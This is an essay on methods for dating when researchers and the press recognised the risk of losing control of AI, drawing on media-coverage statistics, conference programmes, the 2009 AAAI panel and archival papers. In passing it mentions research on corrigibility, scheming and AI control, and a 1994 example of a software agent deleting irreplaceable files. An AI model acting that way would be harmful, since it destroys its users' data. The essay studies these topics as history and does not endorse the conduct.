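The sharpest change in the New York Times series began in 2009. Fast and Horvitz say its cause is unclear, but they note that it followed both the revival of neural networks for language and perception, and a front-page Times story in July 2009 about a meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar in California. Horvitz had convened the professional panel that held the meeting, so he was studying the effects of an event he had helped to organise, which is a good reason for someone else to repeat the analysis.

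The first explanation belongs to the capability account. The second fits the theory of epistemic communities, or the idea of a policy entrepreneur who gets a worry into the newspaper. Neither obviously explains the rise in coverage, which began in 2009. Neural networks made their most striking advances from 2012, three years later, and the progress of 2009 was visible mainly to specialists. A story about the meeting and researchers' fears might lead to more stories about those fears, but it's hard to see why it would increase coverage of every kind of AI for years.

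Fast and Horvitz date the rise to late 2009 but counted articles by year. Yearly totals can't show whether the increase came before or after the July story. Monthly counts could, and a researcher could also use them to test for leads and lags, meaning whether changes in one series regularly come before changes in another. The six months of data below are invented.

| Month | Articles on new AI systems | Articles on loss of control |
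|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 |

Within the same month, the two columns are slightly negatively correlated (−0.2, on a scale from −1 to 1). If the researcher pairs each month's count of articles on new systems with the count of articles on loss of control two months later, the correlation is 1. A single pair of peaks could easily be a coincidence, but the pattern would be hard to dismiss if twenty advances in thirty years were each followed by a rise in articles on loss of control.

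If the capability account is right, articles about new systems should increase first, and articles about fears of losing control should follow. If the community account is right, articles about those fears should increase after the experts' meetings, open letters and books, even in months when no impressive system appeared, and should quote members of the community. If both kinds of article increase together and in proportion, the null account is enough to explain the coverage.

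The Times alone has too few articles for monthly analysis. Its 231 mentions over 365 months average about 0.6 a month, so most months would have one or none. A single reporter who takes an interest in AI can also change the count at one newspaper. Pooling ten or twenty newspapers would help, but less than if their coverage were independent, because newspapers copy each other and use the same news agencies.

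For the question about 2009, comparing newspapers may work better than comparing months. The Times ran the Asilomar story, so a researcher could look for newspapers, perhaps in other languages, that never mentioned the meeting. If their coverage of AI also began to climb in late 2009, the story was not necessary for the rise. The story becomes a much more plausible cause if their coverage stayed flat until 2012.

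### Five million tweets and Congress

Newspaper coverage matters to both political theories mainly because it might influence officials. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tested for leads and lags in American politics between 2017 and 2019. The data were 4,895,518 tweets from the public with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI from members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles containing "artificial intelligence". Schiff used keyword lists to identify messages that framed AI as a matter of ethics, economic innovation or competition between countries. A message could have more than one frame.

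Schiff first compared the series within the same week. The table shows how many more tweets Congress posted in weeks when the public was one standard deviation busier than usual. The last column gives the probability of finding a link at least that strong by chance if none existed.

| Subject of the tweets | Extra tweets from Congress | Usual weekly number | Increase | Chance by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
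| All AI | 1.49 | 6.66 | 22.4% | 0.3% |
| Innovation | 0.46 | 2.28 | 20.2% | 1.5% |
| Ethics | 0.26 | 1.98 | 13.1% | 14.9% |
| Competition | 0.03 | 0.81 | 3.7% | 73.3% |

A link within the same week cannot show who moved first, so Schiff also used vector autoregression. The name is forbidding but the idea is simple. The method tries to forecast each group's attention from the recent past of every group, its own included. With two weeks of history, the forecast for Congress is

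C(t) = a + b₁C(t−1) + b₂C(t−2) + c₁P(t−1) + c₂P(t−2) + d₁N(t−1) + d₂N(t−2) + error

where *C*, *P* and *N* are the attention of Congress, the public and the newspaper in each week, and the computer finds the values of *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* that fit the data best. Two matching equations forecast the public and the newspaper. If last week's public tweets improve the forecast for Congress beyond what Congress's own past tweets provide, public attention leads attention in Congress. The researcher can then imagine a sudden burst of public tweets and follow its effects through the equations for several weeks.

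Public attention led attention in Congress and accounted for about 9–10% of its variation. Congress had no comparable effect on the public. The evidence that the Times influenced Congress was weaker. Attention in the two rose together within the same week, but in the forecasting model the newspaper's effect on Congress was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. These three years of data give only limited support to the claim that press coverage put AI on the agenda.

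When Schiff ran the analysis separately for each frame, public attention led Congress on innovation but not on ethics. The ethics result is uncertain because members of Congress sent only 413 tweets in that frame in three years, so a moderate effect would be hard to detect, and the gap between 20.2% and 13.1% in the table could be due to chance. Over the period, ethics grew from almost none of Congress's AI tweets to about half, while its share of the public's rose only from about 5–6% to 8%. Something other than the public's tweets must have driven most of the increase in Congress. Experts advising Congress are an obvious candidate, but the study did not measure their activity.

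The ethics frame also covers much more than AI risk, and Schiff notes that a separate "AI safety" frame became popular later. The study therefore can't show whether public fear of losing control of AI influences Congress.

Keyword counts are also hard to compare between tweets and newspaper articles, because an article has hundreds of words in which a keyword can appear and a tweet has a few dozen. By Schiff's keyword lists, about 5% of the public tweets were about ethics, against 68% of the Times articles, and 90% of those articles were also about innovation. Changes over time within one series are still informative, but the gap between the two doesn't show that journalists cared about ethics more than ten times as much as the public did.

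### Why a lead is not a cause

One series can predict another without affecting it. Suppose a company releases an impressive AI system on a Friday. Enthusiasts tweet about it that evening, but congressional staff don't tweet about it until the following week. The public's tweets would predict those from Congress even if nobody in Congress had read them, because both groups were responding to the release and the public responded faster.

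Expectations can even reverse the order. If a Senate committee announces a hearing on AI two weeks ahead, people will discuss it before it takes place and senators will tweet about it on the day, so the discussion comes first even though the hearing caused it.

Schiff warns against a strictly causal reading and notes that the models leave out elections and focusing events. The study still suggests that hidden causes are less likely where influence appears to run in only one direction, as it does from the public to Congress. But a shared cause would produce the same one-way pattern if enthusiasts always reacted within hours and congressional offices always took a week. People who tweet with the hashtag #AI are also an unusual sample of the public, and probably include many who work in the industry and hear its news early.

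A researcher could fix part of the problem by adding the dates of major releases, hearings and elections to the equations and checking whether public attention still improves the forecast. A stronger test would use something that changed press coverage but had no other connection with AI, such as a strike at one newspaper or a disaster that filled the front pages. If officials paid less attention to AI after weeks when unrelated news had crowded it out of the papers, that would be much better evidence that coverage affects them.

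The same method would suit Britain in 2022 and 2023, using weekly counts of newspaper articles on loss of control, speeches in Parliament on the same subject, and new AI systems. About a hundred weeks of data would allow only a simple model, but it could show whether the newspapers or Parliament took up the danger first, which the yearly figures cannot.

### Counts since ChatGPT

Fast and Horvitz's series ends more than six years before ChatGPT's release. Several people have since counted coverage of AI's dangers, but nobody seems to have published a yearly count of articles about loss of control that reaches 2026.

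The steepest rise in coverage is in the Wall Street Journal. Shen searched 387,051 articles from 2016 to 2025 for those containing both a word for AI and a word for risk. These made up 0.31% of the newspaper's articles in 2016 and 7.70% in 2025, about a twenty-five-fold increase, with the sharpest growth after 2022.

The search was very broad. It matched any article that contained a term for AI and any of 139 forms of words for risk, including "fear", "crisis" and "uncertainty", however far apart they were. A business newspaper's report on a chipmaker's shares could qualify by mentioning AI in one paragraph and fear of a recession in another. Shen knew this, and used software to sort the articles into 18 topics before reading 20 leading examples of each. In four topics, at most three of the 20 examples discussed any harm from AI.

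Shen then matched the other 14 topics to a standard catalogue of AI risks by the similarity of their wording. The category for the safety and failures of AI systems, the closest to loss of control, received no weight. The collection does include articles about the danger, since one of Shen's example headlines concerns an AI pioneer's fear of human extinction. They were probably too few, or too scattered among other subjects, to form their own topic. The twenty-five-fold rise in "AI risk" coverage may therefore include little coverage of AI risk in the narrow sense.

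The Journal figures are shares of all articles, so they mix growing worry with growing interest in AI. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) avoids this by looking only at coverage of AI and related systems before and after the chatbot's launch. The share of those articles that used the language of danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, a relative increase of less than a fifth. The two results come from different newspapers and periods, so the comparison is rough, but together they suggest that most of the growth in coverage of AI's dangers came from growth in coverage of AI overall. The null account therefore explains quite a lot about coverage of danger in general. It could still fail badly for loss of control, because a broad count of danger can hide changes in that one topic, as it can among safety papers.

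Unexplained references to "AI risks" or "AI dangers" also became more common after the launch. These are hard for a historian to interpret, because a report that ministers were worried about "the risks of AI" might refer to extinction, unemployment or fake photographs, and different readers in late 2023 could have understood it in any of these ways.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, give the best breakdown of the dangers newspapers write about. They used a language model to find and classify the harms in 12,385 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the US articles, 20.0% covered the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, 37.3% covered social, economic and environmental harms, and 31.1% covered deliberate misuse, with some articles covering more than one.

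The 20.0% figure is an upper limit on coverage of loss of control, and probably well above the true share, because the category also includes chatbots that work badly. Allaham and colleagues found that, within this category, left-leaning American outlets mostly wrote about unreliable or easily tricked systems, while right-leaning outlets concentrated on dangerous capabilities, extinction and loss of control. A historian who read only one side's newspapers could therefore misdate the recognition of AI risk by years.

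Allaham and colleagues could download only 17.5% of the articles on their list, partly because many were behind paywalls, so their sample may be missing the newspapers that officials are most likely to read. They also report a single figure for the whole period, so readers cannot tell from it what changed when ChatGPT appeared.

The OECD runs a monitor whose coverage extends beyond 2024. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the underlying service processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening into a single event, so stories that newspapers copy from each other are not counted separately. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes, such as synthetic media, child safety and cyberattacks, and finds that some are gaining attention relative to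 the others and some are losing it. But the monitor is designed to find things that have gone wrong or nearly gone wrong, so it is unlikely to pick up an essay arguing that a future machine might escape control, which is the form that most warnings have taken since 1951.

The only evidence on the surge of September 2026 is impressionistic. *BROADCAST BIAS* (Graham, 2026), an opinion column for Fox News, complained that the main American television networks had embraced panic about an AI apocalypse, and named three of their presenters. That month a WNYC Studios radio programme about the media devoted an episode, *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate*, to the argument. Graham objects to the coverage, so has no reason to play it down, and gives no count. Any tally of articles that mention the danger would include the column, although its purpose was to mock the danger. Under the one-year threshold,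 nobody can say before September 2027 whether this surge amounts to recognition.

A better count would be inexpensive. Researchers could take 200 random AI articles a year from a few newspapers for 2009 to 2026, or 3,600 in all, and record whether each one discusses loss of control and whether it accepts the danger, rejects it or only reports it. A language model could do the first sorting if people checked a sample, as Allaham and colleagues did with 300 hand-labelled harms. With 200 articles a year, a true share of 5% would usually be measured as between about 2% and 8%. The sample would be too small to detect a rise from 5% to 7%, but it would easily show a rise to 15% and the year it happened.

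## Reading conference programmes

A conference programme shows what AI researchers were willing to hear from one another, while a newspaper shows what editors think the public will read. Programmes matter more here because most of the delay was among specialists. Their dates are rarely in doubt. A programme also lists everything the organisers accepted, so we can calculate what share of it dealt with AI risk, and one with nothing on loss of control is real evidence that the topic was absent from the conference. Insiders chose the contents and risked their reputations if they accepted nonsense.

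The weakness of conference programmes is that they omit rejected papers. If a 1985 programme lists no paper on loss of control, reviewers may have rejected ten, or nobody may have written one.

### Twenty-eight words in 110,108 titles

Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018), in *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research*, counted ethics papers at leading conferences and journals from 1981 to 2017. They searched 110,108 titles for 28 words, such as "moral", "privacy" and "unemployment", and manually removed titles that used a word in an unrelated sense. The table gives their matches for selected years at four conferences: AAAI (run by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence), IJCAI (an international AI conference), NIPS (since renamed NeurIPS) and ICML. A dash means they give no figure.

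| Year | AAAI | IJCAI | NIPS | ICML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 1 | – | 0 | 1 |
| 2008 | 6 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 2009 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2011 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2015 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 2016 | 12 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2017 | 8 | 9 | 3 | 3 |

Matches were rare. NIPS had 16 among 6,509 papers over three decades. AAAI had 6 matches in 2008 and 12 in 2016, but the conference roughly doubled in size over that period, so the rate was 0.017 matches per paper in both years. If these words measured concern about AI risk, the unchanged rate would be evidence against the capability account, because neural networks improved sharply between those years. Stanford HAI's *The AI Index 2021 Report* (2021), which drew on data from the same researchers, found that the number of such papers had grown since 2015 but that the average per conference remained low.

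Titles provide limited evidence of what papers discuss. Prates and colleagues estimated that an ethics word in a paper's abstract had only an 11.5% chance of also appearing in its title, so searching abstracts should find several times as many papers. Yet when they searched the abstracts of AAAI and NIPS papers, the match rates hardly changed. These two results are difficult to reconcile, and it would be best to begin any repeat of the count with the abstracts.

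### What the words leave out

The list omits "safety" and "risk". The researchers also dropped "control", which in robotics usually refers to control systems, and "social", which mostly came from "social networks". These choices made sense for a study of ethics, but they exclude most of the words that somebody worried about AI risk would use.

The early warnings provide a quick check on the search terms. Wiener's 1960 title would match because it contains "moral". Good's 1965 title and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* would not match, and Good's 1970 title, *Some future social repercussions of computers*, could have matched only on "social". The terms "secure" and "fooling" can also pick up papers on protecting data or tricking image classifiers.

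The search also seems to have missed relevant articles. In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, Clarke (1993) examined what Isaac Asimov's fictional rules for robots implied for information technology. The magazine *IEEE Computer* published the article in two parts, in December 1993 and January 1994, but the count shows no matches for that magazine in either year. The search for "law" may have skipped the plural, or the article may have been missing from the collection.

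The count covers only main programmes, which is its largest gap. Prates and colleagues acknowledge that workshops may have discussed ethics more, and argue that the subject deserved a place alongside the technical papers. But new subjects usually reach a conference through its workshops, so a count that leaves them out will date a subject's arrival too late.

### One title in three

The results column for a group of AI journals published by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is very strange. It shows 0.26 matches per paper in 1990, 0.30 in 1991 and 0.32 in 1992. These journals had 64 matches over the three years, while the six AI and robotics conferences in the study had 5 between them. This would mean that engineers writing about neural networks were far more interested in ethics than anyone else in computing, and that they later lost some of this interest.

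The published tables give no breakdown by word, so they can't show whether "law" explains the 33 matches in 1992. It could, because in engineering a "control law" is the rule that converts a machine's measurements into its next action, and papers on neural networks also discuss "learning laws". But 33 matches at a rate of 0.32 imply about 103 papers, and it is hard to believe that a third of their titles contained "law". The researchers should also have removed control laws when they filtered the matches by hand.

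An error is at least as likely. In the text of the same paper, the highest rate for computing journals is 0.08, far below most of this column. Reading the 64 titles would take less than an hour and show which explanation is right. Until then, a historian should leave the column out. It contains about 1,400 matches, against fewer than 120 for the four conferences in the table, so a total across all venues would mostly reflect the anomaly.

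### A better way to code a programme

A better count would cover every kind of item on the programme and record who had chosen it.

| Item | Who chooses it | What its presence suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Main-programme paper | Reviewers and the programme committee | Specialists accept the subject as research |
| Invited talk | The conference chairs | The chairs think everyone should hear about it |
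| Presidential address | The society's president | A leader wants members to pay attention |
| Panel | The chairs or the president | The subject is worth debating, if only to dismiss it |
| Workshop | Volunteers, with the chairs' approval | A group wants to meet, and the chairs don't object |
| Rejected paper or proposal | Its authors | Somebody tried |

Coders should keep these types separate. A conference with 3,000 papers may have five invited talks, and one talk on loss of control would barely change a combined total. For each item, they would record whether it discusses loss of control, the speaker's attitude to the danger (as with newspaper articles), and when it was proposed. The proposal date matters because a workshop takes months to arrange, and whatever prompted it must have happened before the proposal.

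Rejected papers are the most informative and the hardest to find. If a conference accepted no papers on loss of control in some year, the field may have been turning the subject away, or researchers may have submitted nothing on it. Rejected papers would show which. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) note in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* that among the three largest machine-learning conferences, only ICLR publishes all its submissions. NeurIPS and ICML release a rejected paper only if its authors agree. For recent years, a historian can therefore calculate ICLR's acceptance rate for papers on loss of control and compare it with its rate for other papers.

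In the same study, Nishi and colleagues followed 446 papers that ICLR had rejected, or the authors had withdrawn, after a reviewer raised an ethical concern. In 83% of cases the authors resubmitted the work elsewhere without changing the methods or procedures in question, though about a third of all the resubmissions discussed the concern differently. Titles and abstracts can therefore change faster than the research they describe, so a sudden rise in papers that mention safety may partly reflect existing projects described in new terms.

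As with citations, two people should code the items separately, by hand. Simple agreement between them is a poor check when the subject is rare. Suppose that each coder marks 20 of 1,000 items as being about loss of control, but only 10 of the items are the same. The coders agree on 98% of items, almost all of them irrelevant. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

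Chance agreement here is 0.02² + 0.98², or about 0.961, so

κ = (0.98 − 0.961) ÷ (1 − 0.961) ≈ 0.49

which is only moderate. Silva met the same problem with language models as coders. Two models agreed 85% of the time on whether ethics or safety was central to a paper, but kappa was 0.46, because most papers passed the test anyway.

Careful coders can't make up for a vague definition. Silva also compared labels with Roytburg and Miller, who had classified many of the same papers. The two studies agreed on most ethics papers, but of the 1,882 matched papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety, Silva's screening classified only 27% as safety, with 31% as reliability and 32% as ordinary machine learning. Most of this disagreement comes from Silva's narrower definition. A historian of AI risk needs a definition at least as narrow, written down before anyone reads the programmes.

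### A research problem in 1994

AAAI's one match in 1994 is probably *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994), which the search would have found by its use of Asimov's word "law". Weld and Etzioni called the paper a "call to arms" and argued that, before releasing software agents into the world, researchers needed a credible way to stop them from doing harm while obeying orders. In one example, a user tells a program to free some disk space, and it deletes irreplaceable files.

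Weld and Etzioni proposed two commands. "Dont-disturb" forbids the agent from causing a given kind of damage, even if a person orders it to. "Restore" tells the agent to clean up after itself unless that conflicts with the person's order. Before adding an action to its plan, the agent checks whether the action would violate a dont-disturb rule. If so, it looks for a way around the problem, such as backing up a file before deleting it, and refuses the action if it can't find one. The method assumed that the agent knew everything relevant about its world and was the only thing changing it.

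A strict coder would exclude the paper because these agents were nowhere near as capable as people, while a more lenient one would include it as a version of Wiener's warning about machines with the wrong purpose. Its references include Asimov's fiction and a survey of software safety, but not Wiener, Good or Turing, so it is poor evidence that the early warnings had been passed on. The proceedings listed the paper under planning, so a historian who read only the headings would miss it.

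The multiple streams account has difficulty explaining the 1994 paper. The field is supposed to have lacked workable research problems, yet a main AI conference published one that year, with an algorithm attached. If a shortage of such problems had been keeping researchers away, more of them should have taken up the topic afterwards. *Revisiting Asimov's First Law* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2001) is one reply, but it appeared seven years later at a workshop and so falls outside the count by Prates and colleagues. A defender of the account could say that the solution was available before a policy window opened. The capability account offers a simpler explanation, that few agents in 1994 could do much damage. The community account also fits, because no organised group existed to take up the paper's call.

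### The presidential panel of 2008–09

The panel on long-term AI futures dealt with AI risk much more directly. Horvitz, who commissioned it as president, chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The 25 members listed in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* included prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Barbara Grosz, as well as Oren Etzioni and Milind Tambe, who had each written about Asimov's first law. Nobody on the list came from Yudkowsky's or Bostrom's institute.

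The panel's terms of reference, which AAAI still publishes, mention Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity. They commit the panel to responding to concerns about "the potential for loss of human control of computer-based intelligences". So by 2008 the field's main professional association had read the early warnings and thought they needed an answer.

In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) wrote that the panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The group that had studied these questions suggested explaining to the public how unlikely such outcomes were. But members saw value in research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers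 could study how likely one was.

Coding the panel only by topic would date recognition to 2009, as the loosest threshold does. Coding its stance as well would class it as a considered rejection with a modest research proposal. The panel is also good evidence about the reasons for the silence, because its members had heard the argument and didn't find it convincing. Prates and colleagues count no matches at IJCAI 2009, although the panel gave a briefing there.

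The panel fits the theory that an entrepreneur inside the field put AI risk on the agenda, since an AAAI president can commission a study without persuading a programme committee. The earlier policy reports on AAAI's website, from 1994 and 1995, are about government research and national information infrastructure, which mildly suggests that Horvitz chose the panel's subject.

The panel could also have been a response to progress in AI, but its own report makes this less likely. Horvitz and Selman contrasted their meeting with the 1975 conference on genetic engineering, also held at Asilomar, where biologists faced an urgent problem. They wrote that AI's progress had been "relatively graceful" and that researchers openly called its pace somewhat disappointing, though they also mentioned the growing use of AI in real applications. Some panellists thought the sense of urgency came from non-experts,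 and the report cites a book and a forthcoming film called *The Singularity Is Near*.

Public alarm of this kind supports the idea that outsiders put the subject on the field's agenda. AAAI consulted its own members, so the case does not support Haas's version, in which uncertain decision-makers turn to a community of experts. The interest account also fits badly, because a panel that proposed to reassure the public was not using fear to sell anything.

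Selman's slides *Intelligence Explosion*, from about five years later, described what had changed. In 2009 the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed too alarmist. By the time of the slides, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception was "starting to work (finally!)" after more than fifty years. Robots could now see and hear, so planning and reasoning techniques that assumed these abilities became usable.

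This is some of the best evidence for the capability account among researchers, because it comes from a chair of the sceptical panel and names a specific technical cause. But it is one person's explanation of why others changed their minds, and scientists may prefer to say that results persuaded them, not campaigners. The slides also contain some of the campaigners' language. Selman listed "Friendly AI by design" among the possible remedies and credited the AI researcher Stuart Russell, but "Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's phrase.

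### Workshops and special tracks

Organised advocates entered the main conferences partly through workshops. AAAI's January 2015 conference included a workshop on AI and ethics, where researchers from Yudkowsky's institute and one from Bostrom's presented *Corrigibility*, a paper on designing machines that do not resist correction. The open letter on safe AI appeared the same month, so it can't have caused the workshop, which the organisers must have planned in 2014. Anyone relying on the title count would think interest had dipped, since AAAI's matches fell from 5 in 2014 to 3 in 2015.

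This workshop fits the community account better than the 2009 panel does, because known members of the community brought their own research problem to the field's main conference. The capability account can still explain why the chairs accepted the workshop by then. The organisers' original proposal, if it survives, might show whether they appealed to recent results, to Bostrom's book or to neither.

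In June 2016 ICML held a workshop called "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild", on systems that face conditions unlike those they were trained on. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out the same month. In Kingdon's terms, workable problems and a place to discuss them arrived together, in language that would not offend a sceptical colleague. The workshop is hard to find because its title contains neither "safety" nor "risk". *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) dates the steady growth of safety publications from 2016 and attributes part of it to the spread of deep learning, an assumption it does not test.

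A special track is a stronger sign of acceptance than a workshop, because its papers join the main proceedings. AAAI created a special track on safe and robust AI for its February 2023 conference. Papers were due in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT appeared, so the track cannot have been a reaction to it. A supporter of the capability account would have to attribute the track to earlier systems. "Safe and robust" also covers ordinary reliability, and AAAI did not add a special track on alignment until its 2025 conference.

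AI ethics gained two conferences of its own in 2018, AIES and FAccT. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) counts 1,775 papers at them up to July 2025. Silva found 97% of safety papers at the general conferences, so a historian who looked only at those conferences after 2018 would underestimate interest in ethics much more than interest in safety.

### The programmes up to 2026

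According to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), five leading conferences published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, so only shares are worth comparing. (The first figure is slightly low because IJCAI did not meet that year.)

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts papers on "responsible AI", which includes privacy, fairness and explainability as well as safety. The number at six conferences rose from 329 in 2019 to 1,521 in 2025. At the four general conferences among them, however, these papers made up about 8% of the total in 2025, a share Stanford HAI describes as flat since 2019. The null account therefore fits the figures for responsible AI as a whole well.

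It fits the figures for safety in the narrower sense much less well. Silva found that safety's share of accepted papers, in this sense, rose about thirteenfold between 2020 and 2025. The sharpest change was from 160 papers in 2023 to 580 in 2024. Many papers for the 2023 conferences were due before ChatGPT's release or within a few months of it, so 2024 was the first year in which most authors had time to respond. The timing fits the capability account, but the extinction statement and the first government institutes also date from 2023.

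In 2020, 17.6% of Silva's safety papers were on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of ideal decision-makers that Yudkowsky's institute had championed. By 2025 the share was 0.6%. The number of agent foundations papers rose only from about 6 to 8, while safety papers as a whole increased 38-fold. If the early community had simply converted the field to its own research programme, agent foundations should have grown along with everything else. Most of the growth was instead in work on attacking, testing and constraining language models, which researchers could hardly have done before such models existed. A defender of the community account can reply that the community changed its own research priorities too.

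Like Prates and colleagues, Silva left out workshops. Silva also left out the separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where tests of dangerous capabilities might well appear. This may partly explain why only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers dealt with control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk.

The number of ICLR submissions that a reviewer flagged for ethics review also rose, from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026, according to Nishi and colleagues. The flags cover matters such as privacy and discrimination. To measure concern about loss of control, a researcher would have to pick out any flags on that subject and divide their number by each year's total submissions.

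AAAI has since held another panel like the one of 2008–09. Francesca Rossi, then its outgoing president, led the panel, whose report AAAI (2025) published in March 2025 with separate chapters on ethics and safety and on artificial general intelligence. AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) introduces a follow-up discussion of artificial general intelligence in which Horvitz spoke. A panel's conclusions can change simply because a president invites different people. A researcher could avoid that problem by comparing what Horvitz and anyone else who took part both times said in 2009 and 2025, and could ask them why any of their views had changed.

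## Searching archives and mailing lists

Citations, newspapers and conference programmes record only what people chose to make public. An AI researcher who published nothing about loss of control in 1965 may never have encountered the idea, may have thought it foolish, or may have agreed with it and kept quiet. These cases look the same in a count of public sources, but letters, minutes, interviews and private messages can reveal which one is true. The rival theories make different predictions about what these private sources contain.

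### Three kinds of silence

Most researchers had probably heard the general idea. *Will the Computer Outwit Man?* (Burck, 1964), an article in the business magazine *Fortune*, described a fear that computers would become intelligent enough to push most people into a "humiliating and intolerably inferior role". But a person could know of this fear without knowing the argument for it. Someone who read *Fortune* but not *Science* could easily have missed Wiener's point that a machine may act too fast for its owner to stop it.

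Other researchers encountered the argument and rejected it. Arthur Samuel did so in print in 1960, and about half of the computer scientists who answered Donald Michie's question about a machine takeover called the risk negligible.

The best evidence for the third kind of silence comes from Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist at MIT. He told Pamela McCorduck, who interviewed him for her history of AI, *Machines Who Think* (1979), that he could not persuade anyone else in the field to worry as he did. Some colleagues conceded the point but thought "it would be a great disservice to the world to mention all this". They also told him to wait until it was more obvious that intelligent machines were coming. Fredkin's account of his colleagues' views is second-hand, and he may have mistaken politeness for agreement.

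A historian can't tell which account is right from the kind of silence, because people can reject an argument, or keep quiet about it, for several reasons. The historian should look for those reasons.

| What the private papers contain | Kind of silence | Account it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion of other dangers from computers, but never this one | Never met | Epistemic community, since nobody carried the argument into the field |
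| "Machines are far too feeble for this to matter" | Met and rejected | Capability |
| "The people who say this are not experts" | Met and rejected | Epistemic community |
| "It may be true, but what could anyone do?" | Agreed and kept quiet | Multiple streams |
| "Our funders would take fright" | Agreed and kept quiet | Interest, with money working against recognition |
| "Wait until the machines are better" | Agreed and kept quiet | Capability |

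Fredkin's colleagues gave at least two reasons, and only the advice to wait clearly favours one account.

A forum post, *Did AI pioneers not worry much about AI risks?*, offers a slightly different list of explanations: the pioneers did publish on the danger but later readers overlooked it, they knew "deep down" that powerful AI was a long way off, or the idea was so counter-intuitive that it needed another sixty years of thought. If the second explanation is right, the pioneers should have been more pessimistic about progress in letters to friends than in grant applications and interviews, which only private papers can show. If a researcher promised a funder human-level AI in ten years but told a friend it would take a hundred, that private doubt would largely explain the researcher's silence about the danger.

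### Wiener, Good and Turing

The Wiener papers at MIT are the most promising place to start. MIT Libraries' *Norbert Wiener papers* (2021) describes 71 boxes and two half-boxes, mostly in date order and open to readers except for items marked restricted. Copies of Wiener's replies become more common from 1934, so both sides of a later exchange often survive. Wiener's article came out in *Science* on 6 May 1960, and folder 281 holds a letter from that month. A historian looking for reactions to the article should start with that folder and read through to the end of the year.

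MIT Libraries warn that Wiener's work with MIT colleagues was often casual and verbal, and that some of it must have left no trace in the archive. Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, who founded MIT's AI project, were both at MIT in 1960. If they argued with Wiener about his article, they may have done so only in conversation, leaving no record.

Some of the correspondence is online. One scanned item, *P. Masani of The Institute of Science to Wiener* (Masani, 1956), comes from box 15, folder 217. The folder covers May to August 1956, a period that includes the summer workshop at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name. Another file, *Correspondence, 1962 November 21-30* (Wiener, 1962), covers ten days late in Wiener's life.

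Letters also survive among the papers of the people who received them. Wiener wrote to Walter Reuther, the leader of the American car workers' union, about the unemployment that automatic factories might cause. SNAC's *Wiener, Norbert, 1894-1964*, an entry in an online index of archives, lists a separate Wiener collection from 1949–52 in the labour archives at Wayne State University in Detroit. Copies of talks can also survive in unexpected places. The University of California in Los Angeles has 14 leaves of *On the Technical Development of Automatization and Some of its Moral Consequences* (Wiener, 1959), a talk Wiener gave at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. From its title, it looks like an early version of the *Science* article. If so, scientists at the meeting heard the warning before it was printed, and the association's own files may show who they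 were.

Good's papers are easier to use but contain less about other people. The *Irving J. Good Papers* at Virginia Tech are open for research and fill 14 boxes, mainly with 41 bound volumes of photocopied articles, reviews, interviews, lectures and correspondence. Good compiled the volumes himself, so they show what he thought worth keeping. The guide mentions only "some correspondence", so finding no replies there to his proposal for an association would be weak evidence that nobody replied. SNAC lists articles, papers and reports by Good from 1956 to 1989 at the British Library. Good lived in England until 1967, so letters about his 1965 paper may well be in British collections.

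King's College, Cambridge, holds Turing's papers and has put many of them online. Turing died in 1954, so they can show how people reacted to his broadcast but not what happened in the decades that followed. They might also help with a disagreement about what he meant. In a 1951 lecture, Turing said he expected machines to take control at some stage, and Muehlhauser lists the lecture as a warning. The essay *Mocking AI Panic* says Turing was making fun of people who feared machines, as Samuel Butler had done before him. If that is right, the usual starting date for the delay is based partly on remarks that weren't meant as a warning. A letter in which Turing explained himself to a worried listener would be better evidence than another close reading of the script.

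### The founders of the field

McCarthy's papers at Stanford are open to researchers. Stanford University Libraries' *John McCarthy papers* lists about 51 linear feet of material, plus 4.6 gigabytes of digital files, dating from 1951 to 2012. The correspondents include Michie and Hans Moravec, the roboticist who wanted to press ahead despite the danger, and their letters are the obvious ones to read first. But Stanford keeps the papers in the order they arrived, not by subject, so a reader may have to request many boxes to find one exchange.

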